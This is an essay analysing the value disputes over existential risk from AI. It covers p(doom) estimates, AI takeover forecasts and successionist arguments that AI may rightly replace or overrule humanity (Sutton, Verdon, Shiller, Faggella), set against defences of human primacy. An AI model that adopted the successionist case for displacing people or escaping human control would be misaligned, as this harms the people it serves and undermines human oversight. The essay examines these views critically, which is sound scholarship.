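# Values behind the disagreement over existential risk from AI

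## What is in dispute, and the three value questions behind it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Researchers, company heads and philosophers put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from near zero to near certainty. They differ in their values as well as in their forecasts, such as how soon superintelligence will come and whether people will be able to control it. Some consider any future without humans a catastrophe, while a few would count a galaxy of thriving digital minds as a success even if no humans survived.

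### The quarrel between Musk and Page

The best-known clash over these values was between Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. In late April 2026, Musk told a jury in Oakland, California, that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page replied that this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to the testimony quoted in Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk called that insane, and Page called Musk a "speciesist", a term from animal ethics for someone who gives a being's interests less weight because of its species. Musk more or less accepted the description, since he cared more about humans than about AI.

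This is Musk's account, and he had a stake in it because he was suing OpenAI, the laboratory he co-founded in 2015, for abandoning its charitable mission. He told the court that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, challenged Musk's portrayal of himself. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Savitt implied through hours of questions that Musk's fears for humanity grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge of the technology.

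The physicist Max Tegmark also witnessed the argument, as a guest at the party in Napa Valley in July 2015 where the two men debated into the small hours. His *Life 3.0* (2017) gives a fuller account of Page's case. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He also thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Tegmark confirms the insult, which he spells "specieist", but does not report Page saying that human extinction would be fine.

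That omission matters because Page's view could be a forecast or a value judgment. If he expected free digital minds to turn out well, Musk could share all of his values and still think the forecast reckless. But if Page would be content for those minds to kill everyone, the two men disagree about values, and no forecast would change Musk's mind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gives a third account of the same party, which falls somewhere between these two. In it, Page foresees humans merging with machines, then many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best of them winning.

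Page has said very little on the record and appears not to have answered the testimony in public. But in 2014, on stage at a TED event, Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal" (Fortune, 2023). The remark fits poorly with indifference to human survival, though it does not settle how Page would rank people against machines.

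Musk's position has also changed. For years he had warned that humanity might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer before the main system takes over). In October 2026 he recast the warning, saying that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could be part of what human success means, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). Later that month he conceded that Page may be right about exploring the galaxy with self-replicating probes, as Fraga noted in *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* (2026). By December he was again refusing to reduce humanity to a bootloader. His reason, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), was that nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable,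 whereas humans have proved themselves on Earth and can serve as civilization's safety net. This engineering argument is a weaker defence of humanity than the one he gave in court, because it would no longer hold if the machines proved reliable.

### How far apart the estimates are

People in this debate often sum up their view in one number, p(doom). Broadly, this is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the term typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century.

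Estimates of the risk depend heavily on alignment, the problem of making AI whose goals and conduct fit what its makers or humanity intend. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained the reason for worry in Toronto in November 2026, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things. Growiec and Prettner define alignment as the compatibility of an AI's goals with the long-run flourishing of humankind. That definition already includes a value judgment, because an AI that brought about a splendid future for other minds but a poor one for people would count as unaligned, even if it was kind.

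Hinton was introducing Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings of its answers and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Field reported for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, recorded that Christiano put this risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Patel's introduction to the interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), adds a forecast that the others depend on, which is a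 one in three chance, on the current course, of superintelligence within a year that could overthrow a government.

Other views fall far above and below these figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which implies a high estimate if someone builds superintelligence. In the December 2026 interview, Musk said only that the chance of superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity is not zero. According to Growiec and Prettner, many economists think both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth are hugely exaggerated. The firmest denial in Tegmark's book dates from December 2014, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks told him that human-level AI would certainly not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. Brooks wrote "No wimpy 99%. 100%" when Tegmark asked whether he didn't mean 99%.

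These numbers are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and time spans. Christiano is estimating the risk of takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. He counts that as terrible even if everyone survives, but under the narrow reading of p(doom), a takeover that killed nobody would not count. A steady risk of 10% a year comes to about 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), and an even chance over three years needs about 21% a year. So Christiano's two figures agree only if the risk climbs after the first year, or if the even chance assumes a more reckless race than the 10% does. Both seem to be true of his view, since he said that much of the risk lies further out and gave the even chance for development at full speed.

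Opposite beliefs can also lead people to a low estimate of the risk. Tegmark observed in 2017 that the people he calls digital utopians, Page among them, agreed with the sceptics that there was no need to worry, but on little else. The sceptics thought superhuman AI was centuries away, while the utopians thought it was coming and would be good. New evidence about the pace of AI therefore bears directly on the sceptics' reason for not worrying but hardly affects the utopians' reason, because they already expected superhuman AI.

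### Three questions of value

Three value questions underlie these disputes. Do humans have a value that other minds cannot replace? How much is technological progress worth? Do more intelligent beings matter more? People can combine the answers in almost any way, and the main camps are roughly the combinations that people have defended.

On whether humans are replaceable, Musk's position in court is a clear example of human primacy, the view that human beings, or human control of the future, matter in a way other minds cannot make up for. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes one account of the party in which he answered Page's charge with "Well, yes, I am pro-human". The opposing principle is impartiality, which holds that equal interests count equally whatever species or material the mind belongs to. Human primacy includes two concerns, that people survive and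 that people are in charge, and someone can hold one without the other. Christiano's remark that a takeover would end human self-determination even if no one died reflects the second. That concern also caused a dispute among AI companies in November 2026, when leaders of Anthropic's rivals objected to what *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described as a vision of people handing their agency to AI. Somebody who cares only that humans live and live well might accept such a handover, but somebody who cares that humans decide could not.

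People who agree about how much humans matter can still disagree about how much progress is worth. One of Page's main worries at the party was that paranoia about AI would delay the digital utopia, but delay is a loss on less exotic views too. The optimists in Growiec and Prettner's survey expect AI to bring an explosion of productivity that makes humanity unimaginably rich. If they are right, each year of waiting deprives living people of something, perhaps a great deal, and someone can favor speed entirely for their sake. Someone who thinks present lives are good enough to protect, or that the riches will still be available later, will wait longer for better safeguards.

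It is easy to confuse whether intelligence confers worth with whether it confers power. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which doesn't imply that the goals are good or that their owner deserves anything. Some people do conclude that intelligence confers worth. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay hostile to this view, describes accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, as holding that life tends toward higher intelligence and that superhuman AIs are therefore humanity's rightful heirs. The essay also attacks utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, for reaching nearly the same conclusion. But utilitarians give weight to an AI because it may feel pleasure and pain, so they would give none to a brilliant machine that felt neither.

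Over dinner before the debate, Page called the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious a red herring. Tegmark agrees when it comes to predicting what AI will do to people, since being hit by a driverless car is no better if the car has no experiences. But a utilitarian can hardly treat consciousness as a side issue when judging whether a world of machines would be worth having. If Page meant his remark to cover that judgment too, his case for digital life rests on something other than welfare.

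### What counts as an existential catastrophe

People's answers to these questions affect what they count as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the modern term in a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks", which defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", kept that phrase and referred to the potential for "desirable future development". AIs that people build on Earth would seem to be Earth-originating intelligent life, so if they outlived humanity and flourished, someone could use Bostrom's wording to argue that no existential catastrophe had happened. Someone else could accept the same wording and disagree, because they deny that such a future is desirable or that it realizes the potential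 at stake.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This definition sounds more protective of people than Bostrom's, and Growiec and Prettner use it that way. Their analysis, which they call human-centric, counts both extinction and futures in which humans survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse condition. But Ord's book extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agent that people may create. On that reading, his definition is almost the same as Bostrom's, and the hard question becomes which machines would qualify.

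*Suicidal Compassion* says that members of the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre Bostrom led at Oxford until it closed, sometimes wrote "x-risk" for threats to Earth-originating intelligent life of every kind and "hx-risk" for threats to humans in particular. On this usage, the danger that humans die out and leave the universe to happy AIs counts as a serious hx-risk but hardly as an x-risk at all. Neither of Bostrom's two definitions uses these labels, so the attribution relies on the essay. AI Frontiers also presents the distinction as a way of playing down human extinction. The labels themselves don't imply this, because someone who considers human extinction the worst possible outcome needs a separate name for it as much as anyone.

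### How values enter a judgment of risk

One way values can change a stated risk is through the choice of definition. Suppose two people both expect a 20% chance that AI displaces humanity, and neither sees any other route to catastrophe. One regards every such future as a catastrophe and reports a p(doom) of 20%. The other thinks half of those futures would be good, because the AIs in them would lead rich lives, and reports 0.20 × 0.5, or 10%, although the two agree about what will happen. A third person who expects a 40% chance of displacement, and counts three quarters of those futures as good, also reports 10%, and so appears to agree with the second while thinking displacement is twice as likely. Asking separately for the chance of human extinction, the chance of lost human control and the share of such futures a person would call good would reveal differences that a single p(doom) hides.

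Values also determine how much risk a person will accept. Two people may define catastrophe the same way and both put its probability at 10%, yet one may want to continue developing AI while the other wants to stop. Growiec and Prettner ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on how much the planner values that growth and whose losses it counts in a catastrophe, including whether it counts people who would never be born. A forecast alone can't determine the answer. Musk told the court that AI could kill everyone, and he runs an AI company. The judge found this ironic, but it is consistent if he thinks the risk is worth taking or that his participation reduces it.

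Finally, values can influence the estimate of probability itself, and this influence is the hardest to detect. Values may affect which arguments a person looks for and how soon he is satisfied with them, though they have no bearing on whether a machine will in fact turn against people. Page, as Tegmark portrays him, wanted digital life to spread and was nearly certain that it would turn out well. Savitt's questions suggested that Musk's sense of danger similarly followed his interests. Neither case proves much. A person who has honestly concluded that digital minds will be benign has good reason to welcome them, so the forecast may have come before the enthusiasm.

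## The view that AI may rightly succeed humanity

The position that Musk attributed to Page is now called successionism, the view that AI could rightly replace humanity as the leading form of life, even if humans die out. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used the word for people who foresee and accept AI driving humans extinct within their own lifetimes. Other writers apply it more loosely to anyone who thinks machines should one day be in charge, including people who hope humans will live on comfortably under the machines.

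Some successionists argue from evolution. They hold that intelligence or complexity is what matters in the universe, and that AI will carry it further than people can. Others argue from welfare, on the grounds that digital minds could have much better lives than people and that there could be far more of them.

### The argument from evolution

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early version of the evolutionary case in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that human culture would soon be able to evolve without human biology, because machines could carry and improve the knowledge that had depended on brains. In *Robot* (1999), he described these machines as humanity's offspring. He wrote that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out" once humans had nothing left to contribute, probably after a comfortable retirement.

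Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, has spelled out the steps most explicitly. He gave the first four below in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The fifth, a value judgment, comes from his other remarks.

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
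2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will go past the human level and reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.
5. A universe with greater intelligence in it is a better one, so people should not resist the change.

The first four steps are forecasts, and together they imply only that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. The last step is a claim about what is good. Sutton supports it with a history of the universe in four ages, in which dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and living things now design new kinds of beings. He thinks people can choose to see those beings as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to dread, and he recommends pride.

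Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, arrived at a similar view through thermodynamics. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He drew on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. Verdon extended this to argue that life, civilization and AI are successive steps in the same process, each better at capturing and using energy, and that people do best to help it along. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive toward intelligence. He has also written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". One participant in the online discussion of *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay on e/acc, thought the movement had read too much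 into England's hypothesis.

### The argument from welfare

In a 2017 paper, "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", the philosopher Derek Shiller used the argument from welfare to defend human extinction. His argument runs roughly as follows, with the fourth premise implied by the conclusion.

1. People have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if the cost to themselves is comparatively small.
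2. Before very long, people will plausibly be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose.
3. Such beings could have much better lives than humans.
4. Future humans would use up resources that could support these beings instead.
5. So humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

Shiller's argument doesn't defend a violent takeover, because it applies only if replacing humanity does little harm to people now alive. They could finish their lives if people simply stopped having children, whereas an AI that killed everyone would do enormous harm. The argument does rely on the impersonal view, which judges outcomes by all the value they contain, regardless of whose lives it belongs to. On that view, the humans who would never be born count as a loss only if nobody better off takes their place.

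In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom looked more closely at why digital lives might be better. Digital minds could run much faster than brains, copy themselves in minutes and live on little more than electricity, and their designers might give them moods well above the human average. A digital mind that was as happy as a person from moment to moment, but ran a thousand times faster on a tenth of the resources, would produce 10,000 times as much happiness from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that gets so much well-being from resources a super-beneficiary. AI Frontiers sees this as a friendlier name for the "utility monster", a hypothetical creature that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that utilitarians would have to give it everything.

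But Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend giving super-beneficiaries everything. They compare three policies: humans get all the resources, super-beneficiaries get all of them, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They estimate that the split would achieve about 99.99% of the best possible outcome for someone who wants the greatest total well-being, and might still achieve more than 90% of it for someone who mainly cares about people, because digital minds would create so much wealth. Once total output had grown more than 10,000-fold, humanity's 0.01% would exceed today's entire world economy. Since nobody knows which moral theory is right, a policy that does well on several of them is attractive.

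The split also weakens the case for extinction. If people can live well on 0.01% of the resources, getting rid of them gives the digital minds at most another 0.01%. Shiller's conclusion looks stronger because he considers the resources of a single planet, where humans take a large share.

AI Frontiers still finds the compromise revealing, since machines would get the cosmos and people a "terrarium". It also doubts that anyone could control the outcome so precisely. Guaranteeing human survival might mean giving up some of the chance of a vast and blissful digital future, and a strict utilitarian would then risk human survival. This is a fair worry about strict utilitarians, but it applies less to Shulman and Bostrom, whose reasons for the split include uncertainty about whether utilitarianism is true. That uncertainty also counts against taking the risk.

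### Who wants humans to die out

Shiller argues for human extinction outright, and Moravec looked forward to it as a kind of retirement. Sutton has said that extinction would be acceptable if people were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button for turning a child off. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Verdon's published remarks show indifference to whether intelligence is biological, which is compatible with accepting extinction but isn't a wish for it. Shulman and Bostrom want a future with room for both humans and AIs.

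In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and longtime critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, argues that the word "successionism" draws attention to people who want separate AIs to displace humans, and away from a larger group who want to become the successors themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for example, has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence. Torres distinguishes the coexistence view, that enhanced beings should live alongside ordinary humans, from the replacement view, that they should take over completely. Torres expects coexistence to end in replacement, because the enhanced beings would have no use for ordinary people who took up space and resources.

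That collapse is a forecast, though, and someone who rejects the forecast can sincerely want coexistence. Whether a world of uploaded minds counts as human extinction also depends on whether a person survives being uploaded, and the people who hope to be uploaded think they would survive.

Merging with AI may not keep humans in power. For about ten years after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but the human now adds nothing, according to an essay on Astral Codex Ten. The essay argues that by the time people can merge with AIs, the AIs will be so far ahead that merging will only leave people slightly less far behind.

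Some philosophers would accept artificial heirs only as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve the species. But if a slow disaster such as climate change or a series of incurable viruses made extinction likely, they would favor building humanoid robots to carry on as much as possible of what is valuable in human beings. They do not claim that these heirs would be better than humans. They even allow that a superintelligence that had destroyed humanity would still contain much of what humans have been and done, and they compare its descendants to Cain's.

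### The worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to turn successionism into a program. He thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. In his talks, he has said that it must be conscious and able to keep developing itself and discovering new kinds of experience and value. He calls this second ability autopoiesis, borrowing the biological term for how a living thing produces and maintains itself. He believes the universe holds far more value than humans have found or could find.

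Under these conditions, a laboratory that accidentally built an unconscious superintelligence and lost control of it would have failed by Faggella's standard as well as Musk's. Faggella has called the current race to build superhuman AI reckless, so on how fast to build it he is closer to some people who fear AI than to Verdon.

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI also attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Faggella described consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it? The audience applauded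 loudly.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected. He wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing" and insisted that this was still possible. Faggella called him brave and told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Most people disagreed with Carson, but their own views differed. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

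### Musk's bootloader post

Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* opens with an August 2014 post in which Musk hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On October 5, 2026, he wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Several readers took this post to mean that Musk now agreed with Page. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) collects their reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his real views. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, took him to mean that people were building a successor species, and noted that Musk had also recently suggested that AI models might be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters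 for its own sake. IBTimes UK, however, thought the post came from someone still worried about safety.

The sentence doesn't settle the matter, because humanity could send superintelligence to the stars and still live on Earth. Musk's interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson later that month is better evidence. According to a Chinese digest published by Huxiu, Musk said that humans could not expect to stay in control of something a million times more intelligent. He said it would treat them as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance rather than ruling them. He proposed building AI to love truth and be curious about the universe, so that it would find human civilization worth keeping.

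If the digest is accurate, Musk still wants humans to survive but has given up on human control, a retreat from the position he defended against Page. His view also relies heavily on an AI's curiosity to keep humans alive, and curiosity is poor protection. Chimpanzees are endangered even though they fascinate scientists, and an AI that wanted to study humans might need far fewer than eight billion of them.

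### How common the view is

The figures in circulation are guesses by one person, Critch. According to AI Frontiers, he estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humanity should embrace its extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10% are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior and the universe better off without us. In 2024 Critch said he based his figures on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to think that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, felt okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals.

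If "hundreds" means 300, then 10% is 30 people and 1% is three. Critch did not draw a random sample, and a researcher known for worrying about extinction probably hears more than most about other people's views on it. The estimates are consistent only if nearly all of the 5% are among the 10%, since otherwise the total would exceed the top of his range.

AI Frontiers uses the same numbers to argue that utilitarian successionists outnumber evolutionary ones by two to one. But thinking that AI will be morally superior is different from thinking that it will be happier, and doesn't require being a utilitarian. Critch has also met people whose motives fit neither argument. Some think humanity deserves to end because of the harm it has done, and others are attached to an AI partner or see AIs as humanity's children.

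The other evidence is anecdotal. Samuel concluded from the symposium that successionism is "not a fringe view", but people could attend without agreeing, as Carson did. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, listed the wish to build a worthy successor among the many motives she had found in San Francisco's AI industry. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks believers are few but hold "stations of great influence", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Nobody has counted the believers, but Lanier's view seems the most plausible.

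Some people who hold this view may also keep quiet about it. Michael Druggan, an xAI employee, posted views on X that AI Frontiers describes as accelerationist. Shortly afterwards he announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". His departure gives others a reason to keep quiet, but one case doesn't show how many are doing so.

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests why the view appeals to people. People who build AI and believe it might kill everyone feel a tension between their work and their wish to be good. Most ease it by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. A few decide that it would not be so bad for AI to replace humanity. This may explain why the idea spreads in AI companies, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

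### Objections and replies

Sutton's four forecasts could all come true and the result could still be terrible. Physicists expect the stars to burn out eventually, but nobody thinks that is a reason to make it happen sooner. Verdon's appeal to the universe's drive toward intelligence also fails to show that the outcome would be good, and if the drive is as strong as he believes, it should need little help from people.

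A successionist can answer that resisting the unavoidable wastes effort that could go into making it turn out well. This is sensible advice, but it supports steering the change rather than welcoming it. Even if AI succession is inevitable over centuries, people can still decide what kind of AI takes over and whether anyone now alive has to die for it to happen. Sutton's first step also describes something people can change. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

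AI Frontiers calls the evolutionary argument a version of "might makes right". That doesn't quite fit Sutton, who said he would accept extinction if the universe were better for it, because his claim is about what is good rather than who wins. His comparison with children is a better reply, since parents do hand the world over to people they can't control. But parents who give up control of a grown child have not agreed to let the child kill them or the rest of the family.

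Defenders of the evolutionary argument also need to specify what there should be more of, and the scientific candidates have implausible implications when taken literally. One standard measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a thing, and by that measure nothing is more complex than random noise. Entropy is highest when matter has spread out into a uniform gas. If the goal were to use energy, the Sun would be far more successful than humanity, since it radiates roughly twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity consumes.

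One of Verdon's defenders, also in the discussion of *Unpicking Extinction*, replied that e/acc treats entropy as a strong sign of being on the right track and not as good in itself, much as Ayn Rand's followers treat money. That avoids the absurd conclusion, but it implies that something else is valuable, and e/acc's supporters then have to say what it is and why it would survive without humans. Faggella answers by leaving the list of values open for better minds to extend. This avoids maximizing the wrong thing, but it makes it hard to judge whether a given successor is worthy.

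Welfare is a more plausible thing to want more of, but the utility monster suggests that pursuing it can also lead to an outcome almost nobody wants. The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that the example proves much, because no one can imagine a being whose life is millions of times better than ours, so our horror at the example may not be evidence of anything. AI Frontiers prefers to give up impartiality and weight each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected, which it calls Eigenism. That would protect humans from replacement as long as humans make the decisions, but an AI that followed the same rule might feel most closely connected to other AIs.

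Another weakness of the welfare argument is that the successors might not feel anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described such a future as a Disneyland without children, full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them. On the welfare argument, it would be worth nothing. Page regarded consciousness as a red herring, and someone who values only intelligence might not mind its absence. Faggella would, so he requires successors to be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça ask only that humanity's heirs be conscious or rational, so they would accept a rational machine without consciousness if nothing of humanity would otherwise survive.

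Faggella's condition helps only if someone can check it, and no accepted test can show whether a machine is conscious. A successionist could argue that replacement is worth the risk anyway. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the machines would be conscious, and that if they are, their future would contain 10,000 times as much welfare as a human one. The expected value of replacement is then 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 times that of keeping humans. But there is also a 99% chance that replacement would end all human experience and put nothing in its place. If people could find out first, they would replace themselves only if the machines were conscious. A successionist who accepts this calculation therefore has a strong reason to wait for a science of consciousness, unless the chance to create the machines would disappear in the meantime.

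## The view that human beings come first

People who put human beings first would object to replacement by machines even if the machines turned out to be conscious and happy. They therefore have no need to wait for a science of consciousness, as a successionist who insists on conscious successors has reason to do. Musk took this side against Page, and Brad Carson took it at Faggella's symposium. Anyone who holds this view needs a reason for preferring humans that doesn't depend on machines lacking consciousness or happiness. Philosophers have offered several such reasons, some of which support protecting only the people now alive, while others support protecting humanity's continued existence or its control of the future.

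### Bernard Williams on the human prejudice

The most careful defence of this view is *The Human Prejudice*, an essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, published posthumously in 2006. Williams was writing about animals and imaginary aliens, but his argument also applies to machines.

Williams begins by rejecting the idea that humans matter to the universe. Renaissance humanists gave humanity a high place in the scheme of things, and Luther thought humanity's fall was of the greatest concern to God. Williams thinks they all wrongly assumed that things can be important or unimportant from a cosmic point of view. He thinks people who feel insignificant under the stars make the same mistake, because they believe human life has failed a test of cosmic significance that doesn't exist.

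From the human point of view, human beings matter a great deal. When rescuers hear that people are trapped in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking how clever or self-aware those people are. Humans are more important to the rescuers than other creatures are, which Williams finds "hardly surprising", since the rescuers are human. They needn't believe that humans are more important in any absolute sense.

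Critics reply that racists could say the same about their race. Williams answers that few racists relied on race alone. Once they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or morals of the people they excluded. By contrast, people openly offer "It's a human being" as a reason, without giving another reason to support it. Williams concedes that this doesn't prove it isn't a prejudice. A critic could say that the prejudice is so deep that nobody can even put a supporting reason into words.

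Some critics would instead judge each creature by traits such as self-awareness and rationality. He asks why those traits matter. If they matter because people value them, being human has just as good a claim to matter, since people value that too. If they matter because the universe is simply better for containing rational beings, the critics have brought back the cosmic point of view.

Utilitarians say that suffering is what matters. Many of them ask what an ideal observer would want, someone who knows of all the suffering in the world and takes it on equally, no matter whose it is. Williams thinks that doing this even for a few seconds would be unendurable, and that anyone who truly acted on it would annihilate the planet. He concludes that caring unequally is "a condition of our existence and our sanity".

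Williams ends with a thought experiment about aliens. They are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies, unlike the aliens in most films, who come to destroy everyone and so make the ethics easy. They have found that too much cultural independence causes instability, so they will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their culture. Williams allows that joining them might be sensible if nobody could beat them, but he asks whether opponents of speciesism would join them on principle.

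Williams then considers a harder case, in which the aliens study human history and conclude that people are beyond reform and that their part of the universe will never improve until they are gone. Someone who had renounced every merely human loyalty might still be reluctant to accept this, but couldn't be sure that the reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?" People who resisted would be appealing to loyalty to their species. He argues that everyone already has this ethical concept, and that nobody needs to spell it out only because no other creature on Earth can use it or answer it.

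Williams's argument seriously weakens Sutton's case for succession, which depends on the universe being better for having more intelligence in it. It weakens Shiller's case less, because a utilitarian can say that pain matters to the creature in pain without taking a cosmic or a human point of view. The observer in the argument also wants to annihilate the planet after feeling only its suffering. Williams chose that version for simplicity, but an observer who also felt every pleasure might want the world to continue.

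The alien story also doesn't settle how much species loyalty should weigh against other considerations. Williams accepts that people can argue about the merits of any group loyalty, and that such loyalties have often come with lies and violence. He thinks critics of speciesism often have a point about how people treat animals.

### The charge of speciesism

The best-known of those critics is the philosopher Peter Singer. In a passage that Williams quotes, Singer and Helga Kuhse wrote that anyone deciding whether it is wrong to destroy something should look at "its actual characteristics, not just the species to which it belongs". They think killing is most serious when the victim is a person, by which they mean roughly a self-aware being that sees itself as existing over time. A machine might one day meet that description, though newborn babies and people with severe dementia don't. According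 to AI Frontiers, Singer has said that a sentient AI would need a moral status "at least like that of animals", and perhaps close to that of most humans.

Singer and others who reject human primacy object to favoring humans on the basis of species alone. If a woman and an AI had the same capacity for suffering, the same self-awareness and equally strong hopes for the future, these critics would ask why her species should be a reason to save her and let the AI perish.

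*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argues that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and that he ignores how arbitrary species membership is. He also objects to Williams's reliance on internalism about reasons, the disputed view that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about.

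The resemblance to racism is the hardest of these complaints to dismiss. A racist who dropped all the false claims and said only "these are my people" would be giving a reason of the same form as Williams's. Williams partly answers this by saying that a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because the people he is talking about can demand a justification and judge the one he gives. Animals can't, so in their case it is the only question. But an AI might be able to demand and judge a justification, and Williams himself says that anyone who took this attitude toward intelligent aliens would have "seriously underestimated the problem". His answer therefore works well for animals but much less well for machines that can argue their own case.

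### Special ties and Eigenism

One can reply to Singer more modestly by accepting that a machine's pain is as bad as a human's but holding that people may still put other humans first. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's without believing that their child is worth more. On this view, people may likewise prefer a human future to a machine future with more happiness, because humans share a history and depend on one another.

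The comparison with parents has limits. Parents may spend their savings on their own child, but they may not kill someone else's to improve their child's prospects. So special ties could justify refusing to build digital successors, but not destroying conscious machines that already exist. Ties also weaken with distance. Most people have never met most of the other eight billion people, and some feel closer to a dog or a chatbot than to those strangers. Sutton uses the comparison for the opposite purpose, calling AIs humanity's children.

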